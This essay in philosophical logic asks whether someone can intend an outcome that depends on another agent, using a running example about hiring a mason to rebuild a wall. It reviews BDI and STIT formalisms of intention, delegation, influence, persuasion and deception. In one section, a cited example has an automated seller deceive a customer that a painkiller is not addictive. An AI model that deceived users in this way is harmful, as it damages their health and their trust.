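One could strengthen the last requirement by demanding that Ana believe she can make up Ben's mind as well as her own. The objection in the table is less convincing against this version, because the person who thinks she is too torn to decide is mistaken about herself, whereas Ana is right to think that she can't decide for Ben. But the stronger requirement has no reason in its favour, since Ana can make up her own mind about what to pursue without making up Ben's.

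To intend something, a person must still be settled on pursuing it. Ana is settled on the wall, and the man in the beers case is settled on Friday evening. Velleman could answer that this leaves out the difference between decisions and goals, which is that decisions normally fix what happens. Alonso agrees that intentions normally fix what happens, but points out that it isn't obvious why people must therefore *believe* that theirs will. Harman's explanation assumes that intending involves believing one will succeed, which is also in dispute.

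Alonso's own proposal keeps the settle condition but replaces belief with reliance. A person would have to rely on her intention to bring about the result, but need not believe that it will. In the everyday sense, Ana relies on Ben if she keeps Thursday free for him and looks for nobody else. So she might be able to intend his coming even at a 40% chance, but perhaps not if she is making other arrangements in case he refuses.

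### Sunshine

Even if we drop the control and settle conditions, there are limits on what a person can intend. Suppose Ana badly wants it to be sunny on Thursday, and believes that nothing she could do would affect the chances. She has no means to look for, and no plans to rule out, since none of them would bring on rain. She can check the forecast, but she has nothing to adjust in response. None of the three dispositions can guide what she does, so she can only hope for sun.

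This suggests that a person cannot intend something if she believes she can't affect its chances at all. This requirement is very weak, because making a result less likely also counts as affecting its chances. If Ana could do nothing to attract Ben but could easily drive him away, she would still need to rule out plans that would drive him away.

The minimum is so low that even winning the lottery meets it, since buying a ticket raises the chance of winning slightly above zero. But meeting the minimum isn't enough for an intention, and most people who buy tickets don't have the three dispositions towards winning. They keep the ticket safe and otherwise live as if they had not bought it. Suppose that only residents can claim the prize, and that one buyer turns down a good job abroad for this reason. He would be treating the jackpot much as Ana treats the wall. He is being very foolish, but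 it would be odd to insist that he merely wishes to win. Ferrero suggests a somewhat stricter limit, on which a state of affairs may fail to be a genuine goal if its connection with anything the agent does is too thin and fragile. He doesn't specify how strong the connection must be, and there is probably no exact answer.

### Two masons

Bratman's video games test this permissive view. In the case described earlier, a player tries to hit two targets, knowing that he can't hit both, and Bratman concludes that he intends to hit neither. If poor odds were the reason, Ana would be in the same position with Ben. But Bratman first describes a single game in which the player also doubts that he will hit the target, and he finds nothing wrong with saying that this player intends to hit it. The odds on each target can be just as poor in both cases, but in the two-target case the player pursues two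 results that exclude each other.

Suppose that on Tuesday Ana phones both Ben and another mason, Carl. She needs only one and can pay only one. Suppose also that each has a 40% chance of saying yes, whatever the other says. The chance that at least one agrees is then 64%, so phoning both is sensible. But if she intended that Ben build the wall and that Carl build it, she would have two intentions that she knew could not both succeed. There is no more reason to attribute one of these intentions to her than the other, so by Bratman's reasoning she has neither.

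Ana gets the full 64% chance of a wall by trying for each mason, so she doesn't need to intend both. Bratman makes the same point about the player when he considers the objection that the player has a good practical reason to intend both, since that gives him the best chance of success. He answers that the player only needs to *try* for each target.

Bratman leaves open what the player intends. He might intend to try for each target, to hit each one if he can, or to hit one of the two. The last fits Ana best, because she is committed to having one of the two men build the wall. She won't book the drive for Thursday, since neither man could then get in. Building the wall is still someone else's action, and whether it happens is still beyond her control, since both men may refuse. So she can have a recalcitrant social end while merely *aiming* at each man's agreement.

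The argument from dispositions leads to the same conclusion. When Ana phones both men, she isn't disposed to rule out having Carl build the wall so that Ben can build it, so she lacks one of the three dispositions towards Ben's building it. If she wanted Ben to have the work because he'd had a bad year, she would not phone Carl. She could also phone Ben first and plan to try Carl only if Ben refused. The two parts of that plan don't conflict, because on Bratman's way of counting, a plan to phone Carl if Ben refuses doesn't fail when Ben accepts.

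### Long odds

So pursuing another person's action at long odds can be an intention, but often it isn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wall by Friday is worth £400 more to Ana than a wall next month. Phoning Ben costs her £1 in time, and keeping the rest of her week clear for him costs £50. If Ben's chance of coming is 5%, pursuing him is worth £20 on average, so she should phone but not keep her week clear. If his chance is 40%, pursuing him is worth £160, so she should do both. At long odds, then, a sensible person tends to try for a result without fitting her other plans around it, which is aiming at the result rather than intending it. The exceptions are cases like the chess game, where the prize is large enough to justify the commitment.

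Part of the dispute is verbal. Some defenders of recalcitrant ends would accept calling Ana's state a "practical commitment" instead of an "intention", as long as everyone agrees that it works in the same way as an intention and is subject to the same standards.

Velleman's view, however, has no obvious place for such a state under any name. Goals, in his sense, can conflict without any fault in the person, as the academic's do. Intentions can't rationally conflict because, he says, a person can't settle matters in incompatible ways. But if Ana is set on Ben's building the wall when the chance that he will is 40%, she has settled nothing about what Ben will do, and she would still be making a mistake if she also booked the drive. Bratman's explanation fits her better. He thinks intentions have to be consistent because people use them to coordinate the rest of what they do, and Ana can arrange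 her week around an end she may not reach.

Her doubt still affects how much she should plan around the result. At 40%, she can reasonably turn down a lunch on Thursday to give Ben room to work, but she should probably not pay a gardener to plant roses against the wall on Saturday.

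## Logical definitions of intending a state and of delegating it

If Ana can intend that Ben rebuild the wall while doubting that he will, her intention must differ from a mere hope in how her beliefs, preferences and actions fit together. Logicians have tried to state this difference exactly, using formulas that let us work out whether Ana intends something from a description of what she believes and prefers. This makes it easier to notice when a definition gives absurd answers.

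The best-known attempt to define intention in logic is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990). Its principles could serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. In *BDI Logics* (2015), a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig call this surprising, because Cohen and Levesque were formalising Bratman's theory and Bratman denies that intentions reduce to other states of mind.

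### Goals that last

Think of all the courses that events could take, as far as Ana knows. She believes whatever is true on all of them. She has chosen to aim for some of these courses, and in the logicians' sense she *prefers* whatever is true on all of those. Bel φ means that she believes the statement φ, and Pref φ that she prefers it. Fφ means that φ is true now or later, and Gφ that φ is true from now on. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". An achievement goal is then:

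> AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ

Without the Friday deadline, Ana has the achievement goal that the wall stand if she believes that it doesn't stand now and if it eventually stands on every course she prefers.

Ana can prefer something in this sense without wanting it. She picks her preferred courses from those she thinks possible, so anything she is sure of is true on all the preferred ones. If she is sure that the sun will rise tomorrow, she also "prefers" that it will.

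This is a problem for simpler definitions of intention. Singh, in *Intentions*, starts from the idea that an agent intends whatever comes about on all the courses he prefers. In his example, two agents act at once, and one of them can pick an action that rules out every course the other prefers. The other agent still had an intention, which fits Ana's dependence on Ben. But the sun also rises on all the courses Ana prefers, so by this definition she would intend the sunrise.

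Cohen and Levesque add persistence:

> PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ [(Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ) Before ¬Pref Fφ]

Ana has a persistent goal that the wall stand if she has the achievement goal and will not give it up before she believes either that the wall stands or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque's full definition also lets Ana drop her goal if some further condition comes true. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who comes home at night without his key and plans to climb over a wall. He drops the plan when another student arrives and opens the door, although he hasn't climbed the wall or found that he can't. Similarly, Ana needs to be able to drop the goal of reaching Ben by phone if she meets him in the street. But because the definition doesn't specify the further condition, it allows goals that an agent may drop for any reason, and those are hardly commitments.

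Herzig and Longin, whose proposal Meyer and colleagues report, think that a person with a goal must also prefer courses of events in which she will come to *believe* that she has reached it, because otherwise she could never drop the goal as achieved. On this view, a general who knows he will never find out whether his message arrived can't have the goal that it arrive. This seems too strict, since a dying woman can be determined that her daughter finish school, and arrange the money for it, knowing that she won't live to see it.

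Oddly, under the persistence clause, whether Ana has a persistent goal on Monday depends on what she does later. If she abandons the wall on a whim on Thursday, she never had the persistent goal. It would be more natural to say that she was committed and then gave up. Creel (2005) makes the related point in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* that an agent need not be aware of the persistence clause and so can be wrong about her own commitments.

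Singh also objected to a theorem that Cohen and Levesque derive from persistence. They assume that nobody pursues a goal forever. Suppose that Ana has a persistent goal that the wall stand, that she is never wrong when she believes that it stands, and that she won't come to believe it impossible before she drops the goal. She must eventually drop the goal, and she can do so only once she believes that the wall stands or that it never will. We have excluded the second case, so she must eventually believe that the wall stands, and since she is never wrong about this, it does.

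No one in this argument has done any of the work or asked anyone else to do it. Singh's example was Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, being on top of a mountain. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, respond by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. In their version, an agent who keeps a persistent goal and doesn't come to think it hopeless will eventually have a plan of her own that she believes will achieve it.

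### Shoes and sunshine

Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention likewise brings in an action by the agent. Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, write it like this:

> Int φ = PGoal φ ∧ Pref F∃α⟨α⟩φ

Here ∃α⟨α⟩φ means that the agent does some action α and φ is true immediately afterwards. Ana intends that the wall stand if she has the persistent goal that it stand and, on every course she prefers, she does something after which it stands. Meyer and colleagues use Bel instead of the second Pref, so she must *believe* she will do something after which the wall stands. If there is a 40% chance that Ben agrees, Ana may meet the Pref condition but not the Bel condition. The choice between them therefore raises the same dispute about whether intending requires believing that one will succeed.

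Lorini and colleagues object that φ may be true after an action without being true because of it. Suppose a man plans to visit a shoe shop on Saturday. He also has the persistent goal that it be sunny all weekend, and he sees no connection between the two. On every course of events he prefers, he goes to the shop and it is sunny afterwards, so by the formula he intends the sunshine. Lorini and colleagues find this unacceptable, and cite Searle's view that a person can't say he intends that it will rain or that the sun will rise.

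The example is less damaging to Cohen and Levesque's original definition, which Creel and colleagues reproduce in full. Under that definition, intending a state means having a persistent goal of *having done* something that brings it about, after believing that some action of one's own would do so. The shopper need not have this goal, since he is set on the shoes and on the sun but not on having done anything about the sun. But the definition still requires only that the state follow the action, not that the action cause it. Suppose another man is set on walking to the park in sunshine, and will leave the house only after hearing a forecast he trusts completely. He can meet the definition, and so count as intending the sunshine, although he has no more influence over it than the shopper does.

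The formula is also too strict for Ana. It requires an action of hers after which the wall immediately stands, but the last brick is laid by Ben. If she is asleep at the time, she does nothing that meets this condition. In Meyer and colleagues' version, two actions can take place at once, so Ana could meet it by doing something irrelevant, such as pouring a cup of tea, while Ben lays the last brick.

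Sadek and Bretier proposed a weaker link for cooperative cases like this, which Meyer and colleagues also report:

> Int φ = PGoal φ ∧ Pref F∃α⟨α⟩Fφ

Now Ana only needs to do something after which the wall eventually stands. If she phones on Tuesday and Ben builds on Thursday, she counts as intending the wall. But this worsens the sunshine problem, because the man can now buy his shoes on any day before the sunny weekend and still count as intending the sunshine.

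### Histories and choices

A better definition needs a way to express what an agent's action contributes to the result. STIT logics, the logics of "seeing to it that", offer one. *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) classes them among the theories that identify an action with its result. For example, STIT represents Ben's bricklaying only as Ben seeing to it that the wall stands.

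STIT represents time as a tree. Each point is a *moment*, with one past and usually several possible futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree. Several histories can pass through the same moment, so whether the wall will stand depends on the history as well as the moment.

An agent's *choice* at a moment is a set of histories. By choosing, she narrows the possible histories to those in the set. Her available choices partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice.

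Suppose that on Tuesday at six Ana can phone Ben or go on reading, while Ben can leave his phone on or switch it off. For simplicity, suppose also that if she reaches him, he takes the job and nothing can then stop him, and that the wall can't get built any other way. A diagram of this moment is a square with four boxes, with Ana's choices as the columns and Ben's as the rows. Lorini (2013) draws two agents' choices the same way in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*. Each box contains two histories, one with sun on Thursday and one with rain.

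| | Ana phones | Ana reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ben leaves his phone on | wall, with sun or rain | no wall, with sun or rain |
| Ben switches his phone off | no wall, with sun or rain | no wall, with sun or rain |

None of the boxes is empty, because STIT assumes that agents choose independently. Whatever Ana does at six, Ben can still make either of his choices at six. (What she does at six may well affect the choices he has on Thursday.)

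Under the most common STIT operator, named after the logician Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the choice she is making. Several agents together see to it that φ if φ is true on every history compatible with all their choices. If Ana phones and Ben leaves his phone on, they together see to it that the wall will stand, because it stands on both histories in their box. Neither sees to it alone, because Ana's column and Ben's row each contain a box without a wall. But if Ana reads, she sees to it on her own that there will be no wall.

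The sun rises on Wednesday on all eight histories. It therefore rises on every history in any choice anyone makes, so in Chellas's sense everybody sees to it that the sun rises. The *deliberative* operator avoids this by also requiring that φ be false on at least one history through the moment, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* calls more exacting. In the deliberative sense nobody sees to it that the sun rises, since it would rise whatever anyone did.

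### What the others don't guarantee

Lorini and colleagues use the Chellas operator to define what they call "intention to be", which is their name for intending that something be the case:

> AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ ¬Bel φ
>
> Int φ = AGoal φ ∧ Bel ¬Stit(others) Fφ

They weaken the achievement goal slightly, so Ana only has to lack the belief that the wall already stands. They also add a *dependence belief*, which requires Ana to believe that the others, meaning everyone except her, are not seeing to it that the wall will stand. Lorini and colleagues explain this as the belief that her intervention is needed.

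If Ana believes that the diagram is right, she has this belief about the wall. When Ben leaves his phone on, his row still contains a box without a wall, and when he switches it off there is no wall in either box. So he doesn't guarantee a wall whatever he does, and if Ana prefers the histories with a wall, she intends that it stand. She doesn't intend the sunrise, because in Chellas's sense Ben is seeing to that already. (With the deliberative operator he wouldn't be, and Ana would come out as intending the sunrise.)

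Lorini and colleagues have a general result about such events. They call an event independent of Ana if, whenever it is going to happen, the others are seeing to it that it will:

> Indep φ = Fφ → Stit(others) Fφ

Ana can't intend an event she believes is independent of her. Suppose she intended such an event, φ. By the dependence belief, she believes that the others are not seeing to it that φ will happen. Because she believes φ is independent of her, she also believes that if φ is going to happen, the others are seeing to it. So she believes that φ isn't going to happen. Then φ happens on none of the courses she thinks possible, and therefore on none of those she prefers. But to have φ as a goal, she must prefer only courses on which φ happens.

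The proof is correct, but sunshine doesn't always count as independent in this sense. Suppose it will be sunny on Thursday. In the diagram, Ben's row also contains histories on which it rains, so he isn't seeing to the sunshine. The sunshine therefore fails the test for independence, although neither Ana nor Ben can affect the weather. If Ana believes the diagram and prefers the sunny histories, she satisfies the whole definition of intending the sunshine. The definition excludes this only if she thinks the sunshine may already be settled.

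One could count nature as one of the others and treat the weather as its choice. This works if nature settles Thursday's weather by Tuesday at six. If the weather is left to chance until Thursday morning, the problem comes back, because Stit(others) covers only what the others are choosing now. The problem arises because Ana can believe that nobody guarantees a result without believing that she can affect it.

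The definition also drops persistence, since it uses the achievement goal and not the persistent goal, and so it counts some expected side effects as intended. Suppose a man intends to go to the dentist and is sure that it will hurt. He doesn't therefore intend to be in pain, and as Meyer and colleagues point out, Cohen and Levesque's logic doesn't imply that he does. If he heard that the dentist might use an anaesthetic, he would stop expecting the pain, and so might stop "preferring" it before he had either felt it or ruled it out. But by the 2007 definition he does intend the pain, because it occurs on every course he prefers, he doesn't believe that he is in pain yet, and nobody else guarantees it as long as he can stay at home. Restoring the persistence clause would block this conclusion.

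The 2007 definition is in one respect more lenient than Bratman's view, as Lorini and colleagues understand it. On that view, someone who intends a state of affairs must already intend to do something towards it. Their definition requires only the dependence belief, which they regard as the immediate precursor of the intention to act. So Ana can intend on Monday that the wall stand, before she has thought of phoning anyone.

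### Waiting for Ben and getting him to come

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two ways in which a person can rely on somebody else's action for her own goal. In *passive delegation*, she sees that the other is going to do what she needs anyway, and waits. In *active delegation*, she also acts to get him to do it. Lorini and colleagues turn both into formulas. With Ana as the person who delegates and Ben as the one she relies on, they are:

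> PassiveDel = ¬Bel ¬Stit(others) F Stit(Ben) wall ∧ Pref F Stit(Ben) wall ∧ ¬Bel wall
>
> ActiveDel = Bel ¬Stit(others) F Stit(Ben) wall ∧ Pref F Stit(Ben) wall ∧ ¬Bel wall ∧ ¬Bel F Stit(all but Ben) wall

In both cases Ben sees to the wall on every course that Ana prefers, and she doesn't believe that it already stands. The cases differ in her belief about whether he will do so without her. When she delegates passively, she thinks it possible that the others, Ben included, are already seeing to it that he will, whereas when she delegates actively, she is sure that they aren't. She must also not believe that people other than Ben will see to the wall, a condition meant to reflect her reason for choosing him.

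Lorini and colleagues state two theorems about these definitions. The proofs need only two facts about STIT: whatever someone sees to is true, and someone who sees to one thing also sees to whatever follows from it.

*If Ana delegates the wall to Ben passively, she intends neither that he see to it nor that it stand.* To intend that Ben see to it, she would have to believe that the others aren't seeing to it that he will. The definition of passive delegation says that she doesn't believe this. To intend that the wall stand, she would have to believe that the others aren't seeing to it that it will. But if they were seeing to it that Ben will see to the wall, they would also be seeing to it that the wall will stand:

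> Stit(others) F Stit(Ben) wall → Stit(others) F wall

So if she believed that the others weren't guaranteeing the wall, she would also believe that they weren't guaranteeing Ben's part in it, and again she doesn't believe this.

*If Ana actively delegates the wall to Ben, she intends that he see to it.* The definition of active delegation contains the preference and the dependence belief that this intention requires. The only other requirement is that she not believe that Ben is already seeing to the wall. If she believed that, she would also believe that the wall stands, which she doesn't. The proof does not use the condition about people other than Ben.

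Suppose Ana finds out on Tuesday that her brother has already booked Ben for Thursday. If she thinks the booking may be final, she can wait, and she delegates passively. She doesn't intend that Ben build the wall, which sounds right if she has just been lucky. Suppose instead that nobody has spoken to Ben, and Ana is sure he won't come unless she calls him. Then she delegates actively and intends that he build it.

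Real bookings are rarely final, though. Ben can still stay in bed on Thursday, and Ana can still lock the garden gate. Lorini's temporal STIT logic includes the principle that if someone can choose between two histories later, nobody can choose between them now. So if Ben can still choose on Thursday whether to come, no choice that anyone makes on Tuesday guarantees that he will. If Ana keeps this in mind and doesn't expect anyone else to build the wall, she meets the conditions for *active* delegation even though she is only waiting. One could leave out of the tree the histories on which Ben breaks his booking, but then what Ana intends would depend on which unlikely events the modeller chose to include.

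The formulas also misclassify Ana if she is unsure. Suppose she would regard a booking as final, thinks that her brother may have made one, and phones Ben in case he hasn't. She doesn't rule out that everything is already arranged, so the formula classifies her as delegating passively and not intending that Ben build, even while she is persuading him to. Falcone and Castelfranchi's passive delegator *expects* the other person to act, whereas the formula requires only that she not rule it out.

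Using the Chellas operator for Ben's part raises a further problem. Suppose Ana phones both Ben and Carl, and doesn't mind which of them does the work. If Carl builds the wall on Thursday, it stands on Friday whatever anyone does, so in Chellas's sense Ben is seeing to it that the wall stands. Ana therefore "prefers" that Ben see to it, although she would be just as happy for Carl to do it. The deliberative operator would distinguish Ben from Carl, provided the result is that the wall *will* stand and not that it already does. But Ben sees to something deliberatively only if things could still go otherwise when he acts. If he is still free on Thursday not to build, nobody can guarantee on Tuesday that he will, so Ana could hardly ever delegate passively.

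### An order that has gone out

The general who has ordered his troops south, and has nothing left to do, is a good test of the dependence belief. Suppose he has put them on a night train, so that their own choices play no part, and only he can stop it, by telegraph. They arrive in the south on every course he prefers, and they aren't there yet. The others don't guarantee their arrival, because on some histories the general stops the train. He knows this, so by the formula he intends that they arrive.

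At midnight the telegraph line fails, and the general knows that he has no other way to stop the train. The soldiers now arrive on every history, so in Chellas's sense everyone is seeing to it that they will arrive. The general therefore no longer has the dependence belief, and under the formula his intention ends at midnight.

This doesn't fit Lorini and colleagues' explanation of the dependence belief, which is that the agent's intervention is needed. Once the train has left, the general can still stop the soldiers until midnight, but they will arrive if he doesn't intervene. If the explanation were the definition, his intention would have ended as soon as the train left. Under the formula, it lasts until midnight because the others do not guarantee a result that he can still prevent.

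On this point the formula seems better than the explanation. As long as the general can stop the train, he has plans to rule out, such as ordering track repairs that night, and intentions serve partly to rule out such plans. The same is true of a general who has lost contact with his marching troops but could still blow up a bridge they have to cross. He can prevent the march, so by the formula he can still intend it. Once he can no longer prevent the arrival, he has no such plans left to rule out.

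But suppose the soldiers can jump off the train during the night. After midnight the general has no influence over whether they do. The others' present choices don't guarantee that the soldiers will arrive, since some may jump off later. The formula therefore implies that he still intends that they arrive, just as it implied that Ana intended the sunshine.

A natural repair is to also require that the agent believe she can prevent the result, now or later. This would exclude the cases of the sunshine and the powerless general. Ana's intention would still qualify in the diagram, where she can prevent the wall by continuing to read. But the diagram leaves out the possibility that Ben will hear about the wall from a neighbour and offer to rebuild it. If he might, and Ana can't stop him from doing the work, not phoning makes a wall less likely but doesn't prevent it. Phoning only makes a wall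 more likely, because Ben may say no. STIT expresses only what choices guarantee, so describing the effect of Ana's call requires some account of how Ben chooses.

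## What it is to influence another agent's choice

In STIT, Ana and Ben can together guarantee that a wall will stand although neither guarantees it alone. If they act at the same moment, "Ana sees to it that Ben sees to it that the wall will stand" can be true only if the wall was going to stand whatever anyone did. This holds even though nesting one guarantee inside another seems a natural way to describe Ana's phone call.

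### Two people choosing at once

A statement p is *settled* at a moment, written □p, if it is true on every history through that moment. The proof relies on agents choosing independently, so that each of Ana's choices shares at least one history with each of Ben's. Suppose that Ana sees to it that Ben sees to it that p, and take any history h through the moment.

1. By independence, the choice Ana is making shares some history k with the choice of Ben's that contains h.
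2. Since k belongs to Ana's choice, Ben sees to it that p on k.
3. So p is true on every history in the choice of Ben's that contains k, and h is one of them.

Since h could be any history, p is settled.

The square of choices for Tuesday at six shows this. Ana picks a column, which crosses both of Ben's rows. Ben can guarantee a wall in every box of her column only if both of his rows contain nothing but walls, which means all four boxes contain a wall.

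The converse also holds, since in Chellas's sense everyone sees to whatever is settled. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, use this equivalence to do without a separate symbol for "settled" whenever there are at least two agents. The deliberative operator requires that p not be settled, so Ana can never see to it that Ben deliberatively sees to anything at that same moment.

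One could blame the assumption of independence, which isn't obviously true, since two people can't both sit down on the same chair at the same instant. Balbiani and colleagues point out that Chellas originally defined his operator without this assumption.

Letting Ana act first and Ben later is more realistic, but Lorini and Sartor (2014) prove in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* that a delay alone doesn't let her guarantee what he deliberatively sees to. Suppose that Ana's choice on Tuesday guarantees that Ben will deliberatively see to the wall when he decides on Thursday. Since nobody can choose on Tuesday between histories that separate only on Thursday, her guarantee covers every history through the moment Ben decides. The wall is then already settled, so he can't deliberatively see to it. The proof doesn't use independence, so giving up independence wouldn't avoid the result.

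In some weaker logics of action, such as Ingmar Pörn's, Ana can bring it about that Ben brings something about. Lorini and Sartor think that STIT is right to exclude this. They argue that a result counts as Ben's doing only if it might not have come about, which can't be the case if Ana guarantees it. They also object that Pörn's logic doesn't represent time, even though the act that influences someone has to come before the act it influences.

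### Every rational choice

Lorini and Sartor solve this by weakening what Ana guarantees. She influences Ben to do something if she sees to it that every *rational* choice he has will lead him to do it. They call a choice rational if it fits the agent's own preferences among the choices he has, even if it is selfish or illegal.

In the formal model, some of each agent's choices at each moment carry the label "rational". Let Rat(Ben) mean that the choice Ben is making has this label, DStit be the deliberative operator, and X mean "at the next moment". The rational-choice operator and influence are then:

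> RStit(Ben) φ = Rat(Ben) → Stit(Ben) φ
>
> Infl(Ana, Ben) φ = Stit(Ana) X (Rat(Ben) → DStit(Ben) φ)

The first formula means that if Ben is choosing rationally, he sees to it that φ. The second uses the deliberative operator instead, because influencing Ben's choice makes sense only if he could choose something else. Every agent must have at least one rational choice at every moment. Without this rule, Ana could "influence" Ben to do anything by putting him in a situation where none of his choices was rational, since it would then be trivially true that all his rational choices led to that result.

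Lorini and Sartor illustrate the definition with an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. Two people each take a fruit in turn, and the second prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either remaining fruit, but only eating the banana is rational. So by eating the apple, the first person influences the second to eat the banana, without speaking to him or touching the banana.

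The definition has some consequences one would hope for. Ana can't influence Ben to make the sun rise, because that would require a history on which it doesn't rise. She can influence him to ensure that the wall stands *and* the sun rises, since the wall might not stand. She also can't, with a single act, influence Ben to ensure that the wall stands and Carl to ensure that it doesn't. Each man would have a rational choice, and by independence they could both make those choices. The wall would then have to both stand and not stand.

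Influence can also pass through several people. If Ana gets Ben to take the job, and taking it includes offering his apprentice enough to give up a day off, then Ana influences Ben to influence the apprentice.

### What is left to Ben

Ben can still refuse to build after Ana has influenced him to do so. The definition implies that when he decides, there is at least one history without a wall. Ana has only made sure that he would have to act against his own preferences to choose it.

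Lorini and Sartor take their idea of freedom from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a person could have done otherwise if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. A person can be free in this sense even if something outside him determined his choice. On this view, a bonus from Ana reduces Ben's freedom no more than having to pay rent does.

Moore's view is controversial, since it can count Ben as free even if he could not have *chosen* differently. But the formal definition doesn't depend on Moore's view. The tree contains a real history on which Ben turns down the better offer, so people who think that freedom requires open alternatives can accept the definition too. Broersen and Meyer (2014) suggest in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* that independence expresses freedom of choice, which they distinguish from freedom of will and freedom of action. Nobody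 else's simultaneous choice can take away one of Ben's choices, so he has freedom of choice in their sense, whether or not his will is free.

The freedom that remains can be worth very little, since even a man who hands his wallet to a robber could have refused. Lorini and Sartor want their definition to cover threats and bribes as well as rewards, and they leave it to a logic of obligation to distinguish permissible influence from impermissible influence.

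### A bonus above thirty

Suppose another customer has offered Ben a job on Thursday. He values that job at £100, working on Ana's wall at £70 and a day at home at nothing, and he has time for only one of them. If Ana phones and offers him the usual price, he will rationally take the other job. She could change his choice in several ways.

| What Ana does on Tuesday | Value of the wall to Ben | Value of the other job to Ben | His rational choice |
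|---|---|---|---|
| offers the usual price | £70 | £100 | the other job |
| adds a bonus of £30 | £100 | £100 | either job |
| adds a bonus of £40 | £110 | £100 | the wall |
| finds the other customer a different mason | £70 | no longer available | the wall |
| convinces him that the other job is worth £40 less | £70 | £60, as he sees it | the wall |

A bonus of more than £30 influences Ben to build the wall by changing the payoffs. A bonus of exactly £30 doesn't, even if he then happens to choose to build it, because taking the other job would be just as rational. Finding the customer a different mason takes away one of Ben's options, as eating the apple did.

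Ana can also influence Ben by *adding* an option. If she persuades the other customer to wait until Friday, Ben can do both jobs and earn £170, and his only rational choice then includes building the wall.

Now suppose that the other job is worth only £50 to Ben, and that he has heard about the wall from a neighbour and means to offer his services. Ana doesn't know this and phones him with a bonus of £40. Every rational choice he has leads him to build, so by the formula she has influenced him. This is wrong, because he would have built the wall anyway. Lorini and Sartor therefore also define *strong* influence, which requires that Ben's rationally building not be inevitable whatever Ana does:

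> SInfl(Ana, Ben) φ = Infl(Ana, Ben) φ ∧ ¬□X (Rat(Ben) → Stit(Ben) φ)

If Ana's only alternative to phoning was to go on reading, she doesn't strongly influence Ben, since he would have built the wall in either case. But suppose she could also have padlocked the garden gate for the week, so that his building the wall was no longer inevitable. By this formula, she then strongly influences him by offering a bonus he didn't need, and she would also have strongly influenced him by continuing to read.

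To say that the *bonus* made no difference, we have to compare it with what Ana would have done instead, rather than with everything she could have done. The tree doesn't show what she would have done. Lorini and Sartor suggest that an older STIT operator, which relates a result to the earlier choice behind it, would allow a finer analysis of what an action caused, but they leave this to future work.

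### What Ben believes

In the last row of the table, Ana doesn't change either job. Ben chooses the wall because of what he now thinks the other job is worth. A model that only labels choices as rational can allow for his choice but can't explain it.

In *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021) derive an agent's rational choices from his beliefs. Each course of events is good, neutral or bad for him, and he considers some of them plausible. An *optimistic* agent picks an action whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other action. A *pessimistic* agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead.

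This matters for what Ana has to say to Ben. Suppose that her wall is neutral for him, and that the other job is good if the customer pays and bad if she doesn't. As long as Ben is sure that she will pay, he takes the other job whether he is an optimist or a pessimist. If Ana gets him to take seriously the possibility that the customer won't pay, the pessimist switches to the wall, since his worst outcome there is neutral. The optimist still takes the other job, because its best outcome is still good. Ana would have to convince him that the customer definitely won't pay. (With only three grades of outcome, the model is too coarse to express how large a bonus has to be.)

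Bonnet and colleagues say that one agent *persuades* another if she knowingly sees to it that he will believe something. This includes keeping him believing something he already believes. They prove that persuasion can produce influence. Ana influences Ben to choose to build her wall if she persuades him that building it may turn out well for him and that nothing else will, and she knows that he will be able to build it and will choose as an optimist.

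Suppose Ana tells Ben that the other customer has cut her price, and he believes it. If Ana thinks this is true, she has persuaded him. If she thinks it is false, she has *deceived* him. If she has no idea whether it is true, Bonnet and colleagues call it *smooth-talking*. Ben has the same reasons for choosing the wall, and the same ability to refuse, in all three cases.

They also divide deception by how the deceiver expects it to affect the other person. Ana's deception is malevolent if she believes that Ben will be worse off for believing her, as he will be if he gives up £100 for £70. It is benevolent if she believes he will be better off, perhaps because she has heard that the customer cheats her builders. It is reckless if she doesn't know whether he will be better or worse off.

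These definitions require Ana to know what effect her words will have, but not to want it. On Wednesday morning she leaves the house early to drive her father to the hospital, knowing that her neighbour will see her and conclude that she has gone to work. She knowingly brings about a belief that she thinks is false, so by the formula she deceives her neighbour, though most people would say she does not. Bonnet and colleagues come closer when they describe persuasion in words as a deliberate attempt to change somebody's beliefs, but the definitions replace that aim with knowledge, which is a poor substitute.

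Bonnet and colleagues also define influence differently from Lorini and Sartor. Their definition requires that the influencer know what she is doing and that the other person's response not be inevitable whatever she does, but it drops the requirement that the other person have an alternative afterwards. In their main example, an automated seller persuades John that a painkiller isn't addictive, although it knows otherwise, and he starts taking it. His wife Ann then hides the pills. John can now only go without, and they conclude that Ann has influenced him not to take them. They call this kind of influence *regimentation*.

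Under Lorini and Sartor's definition, Ann doesn't influence John, because once the pills are gone there is no history on which he takes them. That seems the better verdict if influence is supposed to work through somebody's choice, because Ann has prevented John from taking the pills and left him no choice about it. Ana does something different when she finds the other customer another mason, because Ben can still choose to spend Thursday at home.

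### Control over someone who can refuse

The definition of influence also suggests a sense in which one person can control what another does. Let ◇ mean "on at least one history through this moment". Ben is *influenceable* by Ana towards the wall if one of the choices she has would influence him to build it:

> ◇Infl(Ana, Ben) wall

She has control in both directions if she could also influence him not to build. With the figures in the table, she has this control on Tuesday before she says anything, because she can offer £40 extra, and he will rationally build the wall, or she can offer the usual price, and he will rationally go elsewhere.

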